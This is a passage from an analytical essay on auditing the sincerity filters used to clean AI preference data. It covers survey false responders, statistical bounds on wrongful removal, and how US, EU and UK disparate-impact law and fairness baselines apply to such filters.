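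| Sincere true members | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sincere non-members | 0 | 9,400 | 9,400 |
| Random clickers | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 125 | 9,875 | 10,000 |
| Removed | 25 (20%) | 475 (4.8%) | 500 (5%) |

The apparent group loses contributors at four times the rate of everyone else, although the filter has removed no true members. The usual significance test gives a z of 7.7, so the auditor would rule out chance and might report strong evidence of bias. Collecting more data of the same kind would make this wrong conclusion look better supported.

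With *g* as the true members' share of all contributors, *f* as the clickers' share and *q* as the chance that a clicker claims membership,

false share of the apparent group = fq / (g + fq)

If the developer asks about membership with a yes-or-no question, *q* rises to about a half. There are then 250 false members, and the perfect filter removes 71% of the apparent group. If true members instead make up 20% of contributors and *q* is 5%, the false share is only 1.2%, and the filter seems to favour the group.

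Without a filter, the 25 clickers would distort what the developer learns about the group. If 90% of the true members judge a chatbot's reply to be wrong and the clickers split evenly, the recorded share is 82%.

Mistaken ticks may also affect official statistics. *Willingness to disclose sexual orientation and gender identity on federal government surveys* cites research finding that transgender samples from US government surveys included more older, married and heterosexual people than samples recruited in other ways. Government surveys may reach transgender people whom other methods miss, but people who ticked the box by accident would also make the group look more like the general population.

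### Mischievous responders

Some people make false claims as a joke. The codebook for Add Health, a long-running study of American adolescents, includes the question *Do you use an artificial hand, arm, leg, or foot?* In the school questionnaire, 1.36% of pupils said they used an artificial limb, compared with 0.12% in interviews at home. WLRN (2014) reports that 99% of 253 such claims were false and that, according to their parents, 19% of the teenagers who claimed to be adopted were not. The title of a 2002 paper by Fan, Miller and colleagues, *Questionnaire and Interview Inconsistencies Exaggerated Differences Between Adopted and Nonadopted Adolescents*, indicates that the false adoption claims affected research.

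Jokers who pretend to belong to a minority often give extreme answers to other questions too, which makes the minority look worse off. In *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, Robinson-Cimpian (2014) proposed ways to test how much a result depends on these jokers. In one of his examples, including possible jokers raised the gap in drug use between heterosexual students and lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning (LGBQ) students from 4 points to 12, according to the University of Illinois College of Education (2014).

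A later method looks for unusual combinations of answers to questions supposedly unrelated to sexual orientation, such as height, carrot consumption and visits to the dentist. *2017 YRBS Mischievous Responders* (Cimpian, 2019) summarises its use on a national survey of American students. Removing suspected jokers roughly halved the overall differences between LGBQ and heterosexual boys, and it completely or mostly eliminated the differences in fighting at school, drunk driving and the use of cocaine, heroin and ecstasy. In an earlier wave of the survey, the same approach left differences in bullying and suicidal thoughts unchanged.

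Phillips, Felt and colleagues, in *A Response to Cimpian and Timmer (2020)*, argue that the method can mistake real minority students for jokers. The screening questions included pregnancy, asthma and carrying a gun to school, all of which other research has linked to sexual orientation among young people. LGBQ students who answered truthfully would therefore look suspicious more often. They add that a smaller disparity after screening does not show that the screening worked, because removing real LGBQ students with serious problems would have the same effect. They accept that some teenagers play pranks, but think researchers cannot know anyone's motive without asking.

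They suggest using a simple attention check instead, such as a sum, which they expect to be unrelated to sexual orientation. An auditor should test that assumption, because other attention checks have shown gaps by race and education.

Filters meant to remove joke responses can also remove disabled people. *Family Characteristics, Transgender Identity and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescence* treated students as facetious if they reported extremely poor hearing, sight and mobility together. This rule would remove every student who really had all three, even if most such reports in a school survey are jokes.

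The dispute over Add Health shows how hard it is to judge a changed answer. Many teenagers who first reported same-sex attraction later described themselves as heterosexual. Live Science reports that the psychologist Ritch Savin-Williams thought many had been joking and considered it less likely that they had gone back into the closet. In Medical Xpress (2017), researchers describe how they looked for jokers by comparing teenagers' answers with their parents' on matters such as adoption. They found that teenagers who reported same-sex attraction were no more likely than others to be jokers.

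Paid adult raters probably joke less than pupils do, because they could lose work, but they may have a financial motive to lie. If a project reserves places for Muslims or pays more for speakers of a rare language, outsiders have a reason to claim membership. They will try to look careful and consistent, so checking for contradictions or asking how many carrots they eat would not expose them.

### Fakes and sincere people whom the auditor supplies

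An auditor can test how well a filter detects insincerity by planting contributions known to be fake and counting how many it catches. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* does this in simulations of a method for spotting unusual patterns of answers. Random responders make up 10% or 20% of the simulated population, and the traditional version of the method uses a threshold that flags 5% of people when nobody is responding at random. According to the paper, detection tends to get worse as random responders become more common. An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can also hide a disparity, because the rate could be 2.5% in a group that makes up four-fifths of contributors and 15% among the rest.

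Planting fake annotators in the data shows which insincere people a filter misses, but not which sincere people it removes. The fake annotators may also behave differently from real insincere ones. In a study by Fleisig and colleagues, agreement-based filters caught simulated random clickers but missed most of the real spammers.

Duplicate answers provide real examples of insincere responses. Pew Research Center compared respondents' written answers and found 172 people whose answers probably duplicated someone else's. These people used 150 different IP addresses, so a search for repeated addresses would have missed most of them. Pew required close matches on at least three of six questions and had a researcher review each pair. A looser rule could wrongly flag two sincere members of the same congregation who quote the same creed.

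An auditor can also instruct some participants to fake their answers. In each group, a randomly chosen half of the participants answer as they believe, and the rest defend a view they reject or say what they think the client wants. The auditor then measures the share of honest participants the filter removes, which is the wrongful removal rate, and the share of fakes it misses. With 100 honest participants from a group and a true wrongful removal rate of 5%, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

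This design has biases of its own. Devout participants may refuse to write that God does not matter, and if they drop out, the less devout remain in the faking half. Members of a minority may be practiced at presenting majority views, while members of the majority may rely on stereotypes that a filter easily detects. People who fake because a researcher told them to may also try harder than people who fake to save time.

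The auditor could instead test the filter on responses from people they have good reason to believe are sincere. They could recruit these people through congregations, disability organisations or language schools and interview them about their views beforehand. The volunteers would probably be more committed and articulate than other members of their group, so the test would tend to understate the wrongful removal rate.

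### Asking again and asking others

An auditor can ask removed contributors what they meant, as Phillips and colleagues recommend, or repeat some questions weeks later, but the people who are hardest to classify are also the hardest to reach. In the election survey, more than 85% of respondents with no contradictions came back for a second interview, compared with about 60% of those who had contradicted themselves twice. If only careful contributors return, the auditor will overestimate how many sincere people the filter removed.

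A changed answer is also weak evidence against the first one. American researchers have found that teenagers who become born-again Christians are more likely to retract earlier reports of having had sex. Some may have reinterpreted their past or become ashamed of it, so a test of consistency over time could fail converts most often. People may also admit an unpopular belief on a screen and deny it to an interviewer.

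School researchers can compare students' answers with other people's. *Effects of validity screening items on adolescent survey data* compared students' and teachers' views of conditions in 291 schools. Students who passed the screening questions agreed more closely with the teachers, which suggests that the screening removed some poor answers. But students who are treated badly at school may notice things their teachers do not. For moral judgements, outside witnesses are rarer and less neutral. A pastor could say whether our churchgoer attends services, but not whether she really thinks it is wrong to leave God out of a condolence message.

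### Choices that cost something

People who sacrifice something for a stated belief give some evidence that they hold it. A developer could let contributors donate part of their fee to a charity that promotes the view they defended. Someone clicking at random to earn money would be less likely to donate.

However, a fixed price would make poorer people look less sincere, because one dollar may be an hour's pay for one contributor and a few minutes' pay for another. Adjusting the price to local wages would help only with differences between countries. Some people already give a tenth of their income to their church and may decline for that reason, and others would refuse any bet or lottery on religious grounds. An organised campaign could also repay its members. Acceptance is therefore some evidence of sincerity, but refusal is very weak evidence of insincerity, and a filter that removed everyone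 who refused would be unfair to the poor.

### Whether an item works alike in different groups

Test designers use the term differential item functioning (DIF) for an item that people from different groups answer differently even when they are equal in whatever the item measures. An attention check is free of DIF if

P(fail | attention, group) = P(fail | attention)

Once the auditor knows how attentive people are, their group should not help predict whether they fail a check. To test this, the auditor needs a measure of attention that doesn't depend on that check. If a project uses eight checks, the auditor can match people on how many of the other seven they passed. Suppose that among people who passed all seven, 3% of native speakers and 12% of second-language readers fail the eighth. The odds of failing are then 4.4 times as high for second-language readers, so the wording of that check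 deserves a closer look.

This method finds items that are worse than the others. If all eight checks are equally hard for second-language readers, the matching treats those readers as inattentive and finds no DIF. Evidence from outside the checks, such as a short conversation in the contributor's first language, would avoid this circularity but cost more.

DIF can also come from translation. Mede and colleagues note that the Polish word for science, "nauka", also means learning, and that the German "Wissenschaft" includes the humanities. Moral terms such as "harm" or "respect" may also change meaning in translation. Contributors who carefully apply the meaning in their own language could then look inconsistent or seem to disagree with everyone else.

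Insincere answers can look like DIF. The study of 291 schools found that questions about school life related to one another differently among students who failed the screening than among those who passed. So if one group contains more clickers or false members, an item may seem to work differently in that group even though true members understand it.

The same comparison is useful for a filter that combines several warning signs. *Practical Fraud Detection and Prevention in Incentivized Online Surveys* (2026) flagged similar shares of women and men as potentially fraudulent overall, 7.5% and 8.8%. But one of its warning signs, the hour at which people finished, flagged 6.1% of women and 2.3% of men, a difference the overall figures don't show. The study made several comparisons, so this difference could be chance. It could also reflect who has to fill in surveys at unusual hours because of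 shifts or childcare.

### Bounds on wrongful removal

If no test of sincerity is available, the removal rates still rule some possibilities out. With R, *i* and *w* again standing for a group's removal rate, insincere share and wrongful removal rate, *w* is lowest if the filter removed as many insincere people as it could, and highest if everyone it removed was sincere:

(R − i) / (1 − i) ≤ w ≤ R / (1 − i)

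If *i* is larger than R, the lower limit is zero. In the previous section's example, the filter removed 9.6% of A and 19.5% of B. An auditor who is confident that at most 9% of either group is insincere can calculate these ranges:

| | Lowest possible *w* | Highest possible *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| Group B | 11.5% | 21.4% |

The ranges do not overlap, so the filter must have removed sincere members of B more often than sincere members of A. The auditor can conclude this without identifying any sincere person, as long as the insincere share of each group is below the gap in removal rates, which here is 9.9 points. Sampling error makes the requirement stricter, because the data support a true gap of only about 5 points with 95% confidence. A cautious auditor would therefore want evidence that no more than 5% of either group is insincere.

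Planted fakes can make the bounds more informative. If they show that the filter catches 60% of insincere people in both groups, then

w = (R − 0.6i) / (1 − i)

Ignoring sampling error, sincere members of B must have fared worse than sincere members of A unless at least a fifth of B is insincere. This assumes that the planted fakes are about as easy to catch as the real ones in both groups.

The auditor must also set the limit on *i* for each group separately. In the false-membership example, clickers made up 5% of all contributors. Using 5% as the limit for the apparent group would give a wrongful removal rate of at least 15.8%, when the true rate was zero. The insincere share of that group was 20%, and setting the limit at 20% reduces the lower bound to zero. To find the right limit for a small group, the auditor needs a second source on who belongs to it, such as a platform profile from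 months earlier, and must allow for true members who never disclosed their membership there.

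## What disparate-impact law offers and where it fails to fit

Disparate impact is the legal idea that a seemingly neutral rule can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects. American courts have applied it for more than 50 years to hiring tests, which, like sincerity filters, exclude people based on a score. The doctrine gives auditors a useful order for asking questions about a filter with unequal removal rates. But it places few duties on developers who collect preference data, because it mainly governs employers and the federal government has stopped enforcing much of it.

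### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), Black workers sued a North Carolina power company that reserved its better-paid departments for people with a high school diploma or passing scores on aptitude tests. Census figures showed that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case involving some of the same tests, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

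The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers because the company had not shown that either requirement was related to job performance. White employees hired before the requirements existed were doing the same work without diplomas.

In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), a case about salmon canneries, the Court made the doctrine harder to use. It required workers to identify the specific practice behind a disparity and to disprove the employer's justification for it. Congress reversed the second requirement in 1991 and wrote the doctrine into Title VII. A case now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

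1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

### Which filter causes the gap

For preference data, the first step is to trace a disparity to a specific filter. A project may lose Muslim contributors because of its English test, attention checks, graders or awkward software, and each of these needs a different remedy. Small disparities also compound. If a group's pass-rate ratio is 0.95 at each of five successive filters, its overall ratio is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, even though no single filter looks alarming.

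Conversely, a later step can hide a disparity that an earlier one caused. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the favourable final result did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects each person the test excluded. By the same reasoning, a developer who gives more weight to the remaining Muslims' responses has not answered the complaint of those the filter removed.

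Some filters cannot be split into parts and analyzed separately. A classifier may combine typing speed, consistency and writing style into one score, and CrowdTruth's scores for contributors depend on its scores for items. The 1991 Act lets a worker challenge a process as a whole if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. An auditor could likewise treat such a classifier as one practice.

### The four-fifths rule and its rival

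The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In *Teal*, the pass-rate ratio was 54.2/79.5, or 0.68. That is below four-fifths, so it counts as evidence of adverse impact.

The agencies called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserved their attention, and it never defined discrimination. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may matter if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The guidelines mention race, sex and ethnic groups but not religion or disability, and they call for regular calculations only for groups that make up at least 2% of the workforce. Many religious minorities in a rating project would be smaller than that.

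Courts often use statistical significance instead. In 1977, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make chance an unlikely explanation. The two methods can give opposite results when nearly everyone passes, as in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Hair tests for cocaine were positive for about 1.3% of Black police officers and cadets and about 0.3% of white ones. The ratio of pass rates was 0.99, but over eight years the gap was statistically significant, and a federal appeals court accepted it as proof of disparate impact.

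Most sincerity filters resemble the Boston drug test more than the tests in *Griggs*. Like the drug test, the filter that removed 9.6% of group A and 19.5% of group B satisfied the four-fifths rule even though the gap between the groups was statistically significant. In a very large project even a trivial gap is significant, so a developer has no reason to rely on the four-fifths rule or a significance test alone.

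### Whether the filter measures what it should

The second step requires the filter's user to justify it. The 1978 guidelines accept three kinds of evidence that a hiring test is valid, and each has a counterpart for filters:

| Kind of validity | What an employer shows | What a developer could show |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Test scores predict performance at work | The filter's decisions match independent evidence of sincerity, such as interviews or planted fakes |
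| Content | The test is a fair sample of the job | The check resembles the rating task |
| Construct | The test measures a trait the job needs | The score tracks sincerity, not fluency or popularity |

Community Alignment's attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt, have good content validity because contributors read and compare answers as they do in real rating. An item about being born on the 30th of February has less. An agreement-based filter has a problem with construct validity on moral questions because it measures agreement with the majority rather than sincerity.

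Criterion-related evidence is the most persuasive of the three, but it depends on a good criterion. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its tests by showing that scores correlated, for some jobs, with supervisors' judgements of which of two employees did better work. The Supreme Court found this evidence unpersuasive, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been comparing. A developer who defends an automatic filter by showing that it agrees with the vendor's graders has the same problem if nobody knows what the graders counted as sincere.

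The guidelines also define an unfair test in a way that suits filters better than the four-fifths rule does. A test may be unfair if one group tends to score lower but does the job no worse. Similarly, a filter may be unfair if one group fails it more often but is no less sincere. Checking for this is close to comparing wrongful removal rates.

The required strength of the justification is disputed. The guidelines list between 19 and 34 items of essential documentation, depending on the kind of validity. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Nearly every filter in use would meet that standard, since attention checks and AI-text detectors plainly have some relation to data quality. A detector never tested on texts as short as a contributor's reason would find it much harder to meet a standard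 that required evidence of accuracy.

### Whether a gentler filter would do as well

A filter that passes the second step may still be unjustified if another would catch as many insincere people and remove fewer sincere ones. In the Boston case, the appeals court agreed in 2016 that the hair test was related to the job, but sent the case back for trial on whether follow-up urine tests for officers who failed would have worked as well with fewer false positives. The equivalent for a sincerity filter is a second review of the contributors it flags.

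The EEOC's 2012 guidance on criminal records similarly encouraged employers to let rejected applicants explain themselves before the decision became final, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026). The commission withdrew the guidance on October 28, 2026.

The Office of Legal Counsel says that the alternative must be as good as the employer's practice in every respect, including cost, and that the employer should win if the point is reasonably debatable. Reading 1,000 appeals by hand always costs more than deleting 1,000 accounts, so on this view a cheap and inaccurate filter would usually survive. The argument makes sense if the third step is meant to expose a hidden motive, because an employer may reject an expensive alternative for ordinary reasons. But an auditor checking whether the data misrepresent people does not care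 about the developer's motive, and can treat cost as one consideration among several.

### The American retreat

In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. Paretti's *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) reports that the EEOC planned to close almost all charges based only on disparate impact by the end of September, leaving workers to sue on their own.

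Agencies then repealed their effects-based rules under Title VI of the 1964 Act, which bars discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department did so in December 2025. The Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor departments followed between May and early July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026). The Education Department repealed its rule on July 23, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In September, a federal court in Louisiana struck down nationwide the Title VI effects rules of the Justice Department and the Environmental Protection Agency.

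These repeals may matter more for preference data than any change to employment law. Title VI is not limited to jobs, so its disparate-impact rules could have applied to a federally funded university that collected moral judgements from volunteers. But private individuals had been unable to sue under those rules since 2001, and Title VI does not cover religion.

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, told the EEOC that its 1978 guidelines were unconstitutional. On October 16, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts. The text was not public, but the National Law Review expects those parts to include the guidance on adverse impact and validation. The agency projected that the rule would be published in November and take effect in January 2027. As of December 5, 2026,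 there was no sign that the EEOC had published it. Until the EEOC does, the guidelines remain in place for private employers.

Title VII itself is unchanged. Only Congress can repeal its three-step test, and workers can still sue. Fourteen state attorneys general have issued guidance saying disparate-impact liability remains enforceable. New Jersey has adopted rules that cover automated hiring tools, and Illinois will expand disparate-impact coverage in its employment law in June 2027.

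The Supreme Court may also change the doctrine indirectly, through a case it has agreed to hear about selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Walsh, 2026, *Can Public Schools Try to Boost Diversity?*). The parents allege intentional discrimination under the Constitution, not a breach of Title VII. The Court will consider whether they must show that Asian American children lost places relative to their share of applicants. The ruling could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

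### The constitutional argument

The Office of Legal Counsel objects that liability for unequal effects pushes employers to discriminate. Nearly every qualification excludes some group more than another, so a cautious employer will watch the racial balance of its results and adjust its practices to correct any imbalance. The Constitution forbids the government to classify people by race without an exceptionally strong reason, and the government may not pressure private employers to do what it could not do itself. On this view, disparate-impact liability is lawful only as a way to detect concealed intentional discrimination.

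Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, found that minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued and won.

In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026), law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that Title VII does not demand racial proportionality. An employer whose test produces a disparity can keep the test by justifying it. They add that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, that Congress wrote the standard into the statute, and that courts owe such opinions no special weight.

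*Ricci* supports both sides. New Haven made a race-based decision in response to the threat of a lawsuit, so the pressure is real. But the city lost under Title VII as it already stood, because a large gap in pass rates was not by itself strong evidence that it would have been liable. One city's conduct does not show how often employers give in to the pressure.

According to the opinion, even a racially neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer who replaced a detector to keep more Hispanic raters might therefore be at risk. The purpose is different if the employer replaces the detector because it mistakes sincere writing for machine text, and evidence of wrongful removals would support that explanation better than a target pass rate for each group would.

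VerBruggen (2026), in *The Future of Disparate Impact*, welcomes the opinion but notes that an algorithm can discriminate without anyone intending it. He would require a challenger to show either that the algorithm uses factors with no reasonable relationship to the job, or that it turns job-related factors into proxies for protected traits. The second test might apply to a detector that flags second-language writers because it treats predictable prose as a sign of AI text. He would also require hiring algorithms to be auditable and their assessments to be explainable in terms people can understand. Few agreement scores or reward models could provide such an explanation for a single deleted judgement.

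### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

European law calls the same idea indirect discrimination. Under the EU's equality directives of 2000 and Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people who share a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. "Proportionate" means that the rule must suit the aim and go no further than necessary. British courts also weigh the harm to the group against the benefit of the rule. A filter that caught few insincere people and removed many sincere ones could therefore fail the test even if no equally good replacement existed.

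UK discrimination law has no four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a sex-discrimination case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal, a ratio of 0.89. The EU's Court of Justice doubted that a gap of this size in a single year was enough to show disparate impact, but said that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted. A majority of the House of Lords then found that the gap was enough because it had lasted for years, but the government won by justifying the length-of-service requirement.

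The directives have since dropped the older test's reference to a considerably smaller proportion, and claimants do not always need statistics. This gives the legal test an advantage over a significance test for a group with 12 members in a dataset.

Claimants also do not have to explain why a rule disadvantages them. In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), civil servants from ethnic minorities had passed a promotion test at 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the disparity could establish indirect discrimination even though the reason was unknown. An auditor can likewise report that a filter removes too many sincere Pentecostals before identifying which feature of their writing or behaviour causes this.

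### Disability law and the single excluded person

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act's separate test, an employer may not use selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, a person with a disability or a class of disabled people, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Screening out one person can be enough, so a blind applicant who cannot complete a drag-and-drop ranking does not need to show how many other blind people failed it.

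The Act also requires employers to choose and administer tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested and not an impairment of sight, hearing, speech or hand movement, unless the test is meant to measure those abilities. Applied to filters, this rule would prohibit a maximum completion time that really measures how fast a screen reader works. The rule is better suited to auditing for disability than a comparison of removal rates is, because disabilities vary widely. A filter that excludes every blind contributor might barely change the removal rate for disabled people as a whole.

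### Whom these laws would cover

| Law | Workers covered | Relevant groups | Evidence of a disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US) | Employees and job applicants | Religion, race, national origin, sex | Usually statistics, with no fixed threshold |
| Americans with Disabilities Act, job rules | Employees and job applicants | Disability | Exclusion of one person can suffice |
| EU equality directives | Employees and many self-employed people | Religion or belief, disability, ethnic origin | Particular disadvantage, with or without statistics |
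| Equality Act (UK) | Employees and many people hired to do work personally | Religion or belief, disability, race | Particular disadvantage, with or without statistics |

Raters usually work as contractors, often through a vendor, and people who join a public consultation or use a free chatbot are not working at all. American job-discrimination law therefore does not cover most people who supply preference data. It would not cover our churchgoer even if an American company employed her directly, because Title VII does not apply to foreigners working abroad. EU law covers more people. In 2023, the Court of Justice applied one of the directives to a freelance video editor, though the court required real work and a fairly stable working relationship. A regular rater in France might qualify, but someone who answers one ten-minute survey probably would not.

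Religion is on all of these lists except the disability act's, but it has produced little American case law of this kind. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that plaintiffs seldom use disparate impact in religious cases. Title VII gives employees another route by separately requiring employers to accommodate religious practice within limits. British law also protects some secular convictions, including a belief in the moral urgency of climate change. Claimants must show that they genuinely hold the belief, so a contributor whom a filter had wrongly judged insincere would first have to prove her sincerity.

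None of the four laws lists class as a protected trait, though France prohibited discrimination based on economic vulnerability in 2016. Elsewhere, a filter that removes people with little schooling or bad internet connections can be challenged only if those people also tend to share a protected trait.

Disparate-impact law protects language indirectly, through national or ethnic origin, which can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose a filter removes 20% of weak English readers and 4% of fluent ones, and that 30% of immigrants and 2% of other contributors are weak readers. The filter then removes 8.8% of immigrants and 4.3% of the others. The gap is 16 points between weak and fluent readers but about 4.5 between immigrants and others, because most of the immigrants read English well. A court would look at the smaller gap, but an auditor who recorded reading ability could also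 see the 16-point gap.

The biggest mismatch is in who is harmed. Employment law protects the person who lost a job or a promotion, and can award her back pay. But a developer may pay a contributor in full and give her judgements no weight, so she loses no income and may never find out. The harm also falls on people who share her view but never took part, and on users of a chatbot whose training discounted that view. Voting law doesn't apply to reward models, but it is a closer analogy, because the Voting Rights Act has allowed minorities to challenge electoral maps that dilute their influence even when every member can vote. The Supreme Court narrowed that protection in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), which limits liability to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

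A developer with no legal duty to follow the three steps can still borrow them, but should change who has to prove what. In court, a worker must produce evidence of a disparity and can force the employer to disclose its records. Contributors can't see the filter's log or force the developer to disclose it, so the developer has to carry out the first step itself. The National Law Review warns that an internal analysis with an unfavourable result can become evidence against the company that made it, so a developer that counts as an employer has reason to involve a lawyer before starting. Such a developer also has fewer ways to respond to a disparity, because the 1991 Act forbids employers to set different cut-offs on job tests by race, religion, sex or national origin.

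## What baseline would count as unbiased

Calling a filter biased means comparing its results with a baseline that counts as unbiased. Auditors can choose from at least six baselines, and the same filter can be biased under one and unbiased under another. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 contributors in group A and 200 in group B, with the added assumption that B makes up 12% of the population. In version 1, 10% of each group is insincere, but the filter removes sincere members of B more often than sincere members of A. In version 2, 20% of B is insincere, and sincere members of both groups are equally likely to be removed.

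| Baseline | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal removal rates | 9.6% of A, 19.5% of B | 9.6% of A, 15.2% of B |
| Group mix before filtering (B at 16.7%) | B falls to 15.1% | B falls to 15.8% |
| Share of the population (B at 12%) | B still above its share | B still above its share |
| Equal wrongful removal rates | 4% of A, 15% of B | 4% of both |
| Invariance to group markers | Counts can't show it | Counts can't show it |
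| Random removal of as many people | B loses 39, not the expected 22 or 23 | B loses 30, not the expected 21 |

Version 2 seems to treat sincere people fairly, but it departs from four of the baselines. By the population baseline, group B is overrepresented in both versions, even where the filter treats its members unfairly.

### Removal rates and the group mix

Equal removal rates are attractive because an auditor can check them without knowing who was sincere. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, identify the assumption this baseline relies on instead. They distinguish the trait that matters, which usually nobody can measure, from the recorded label that stands in for it. If all groups are alike in the trait ("We're All Equal"), there is a case for equal removal rates. If the label reflects the trait accurately ("What You See Is What You Get"), there is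 a case for equal error rates instead.

A recent poll shows that equal removal rates can be badly misleading. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew Research Center study, Mercer (2026) tested three filters on 11,114 US adults. The first used trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station. The second, a commercial prescreening service, looked for inattention, irrelevant written answers and signs of fraud. The third kept only people who gave a name and address that matched a national voter file.

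To judge the results, Mercer measured how much more often people chose an answer when it came first in the list. Careful readers should show little of this effect.

| Filter | Removed | Extra removals, Hispanic over white | First-answer effect, everyone | First-answer effect, Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 7 points | 12 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 22 points | 3 points | 5 points |
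| Prescreening | 48% | 19 points | 4 points | 6 points |
| Voter-file match | 64% | 6 points | 9 points | 16 points |

The voter-file match came closest to equal removal rates but left the worst data, especially for Hispanic respondents. It mostly removed people who would not give their address, and these people had answered more carefully than those who did. Its removal rates were similar across groups because it detected almost no insincerity, and removing people at random would also produce similar rates.

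If the pool of contributors is fixed, removing every group at the same rate is equivalent to keeping the group mix unchanged. If a developer replaces the people it removes, the mix can stay the same even when removal rates differ. TISP, the 68-country survey, replaced the people it removed through its quotas for age and gender.

The best reason to use the unfiltered data as the baseline is that a filter is responsible only for what it changes. For example, *The Consensus Trap* (2026) cites a finding that filters built on CLIP, a model that scores how well images match text, excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates than their shares of the raw data would predict.

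But the original pool may be skewed, and fake respondents may be hiding the skew. Before any filtering, Mercer's respondents split evenly between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, at 48% each, close to the true 2024 result. All three filters moved the sample towards Harris, who then led by 3 to 7 points. Mercer's explanation is that the genuine respondents leaned towards Harris from the start, while bogus ones tended to claim a vote for the winner. If so, an auditor who used the unfiltered sample as the baseline would wrongly attribute to the filters a skew that came from recruitment.

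### Whose population

A developer wants to know what people think beyond those it recruited. A filter that treats every group evenly does nothing for a group that recruiters never reached. Matching the data to the population would correct this, at least for the groups an auditor counts.

The developer must first decide which population to match. Zhang and colleagues recruited in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. If contributors matched the five countries' combined population, about two-thirds would come from India and about 6% from France and Italy together. If each country counted equally, France and Italy would supply 40%. Matching the chatbot's actual users would give a third set of shares, which would change as the chatbot gained users.

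Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, doubt that there is always a definite "people" for decisions made across borders. A nationalist would draw the boundary around a country and a cosmopolitan around the world, so choosing the population involves taking a side. Still, Brazil is the obvious starting point for a developer that sells a chatbot only there.

Matching a group's share of the population does not guarantee that the views recorded for the group are its own. Mercer weighted the unfiltered sample and all three filtered samples to the same census figures, including race and ethnicity, but the Hispanic first-answer effect still ranged from 5 to 16 points. *The Consensus Trap* also warns of "diversity-washing", in which developers fill demographic gaps with synthetic data. A developer could meet the population baseline this way without hearing from anyone in the missing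 group.

### A trusted measure of sincerity

A standard of equal wrongful removal rates avoids these problems by comparing sincere people only with other sincere people. It allows one group to contain more insincere people than another without penalizing the group's sincere members. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that if the filter also catches the same share of insincere people in both groups, overall removal rates can be equal only if the groups are equally insincere or the filter removes sincere and insincere people equally often.

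This baseline needs a measure of sincerity whose errors do not favour any group. For example, two groups, A and B, might each contain 1,000 sincere people. Reviewers label everyone in A sincere but reject 100 people in B because their reasons sound foreign. The filter removes the same 100 people, plus 4% of the remaining people in each group. An auditor who trusts the reviewers will find a wrongful removal rate of 4% in both groups, although the true rate in B is 13.6%.

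Researchers disagree about what a sincerity filter should detect. In the literature that Fleisig and colleagues review, some define spammers as people who answer at random, while others expect people in a hurry to repeat patterns. A filter could have equal error rates across groups under one definition and unequal ones under the other. Experts may also be poor judges of sincerity. *The Consensus Trap* reports that academic and clinical experts often overestimate how much people with intellectual disabilities understand in simplified texts. An expert who makes this error could mistake confusion for carelessness.

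### Changing the marker and keeping the view

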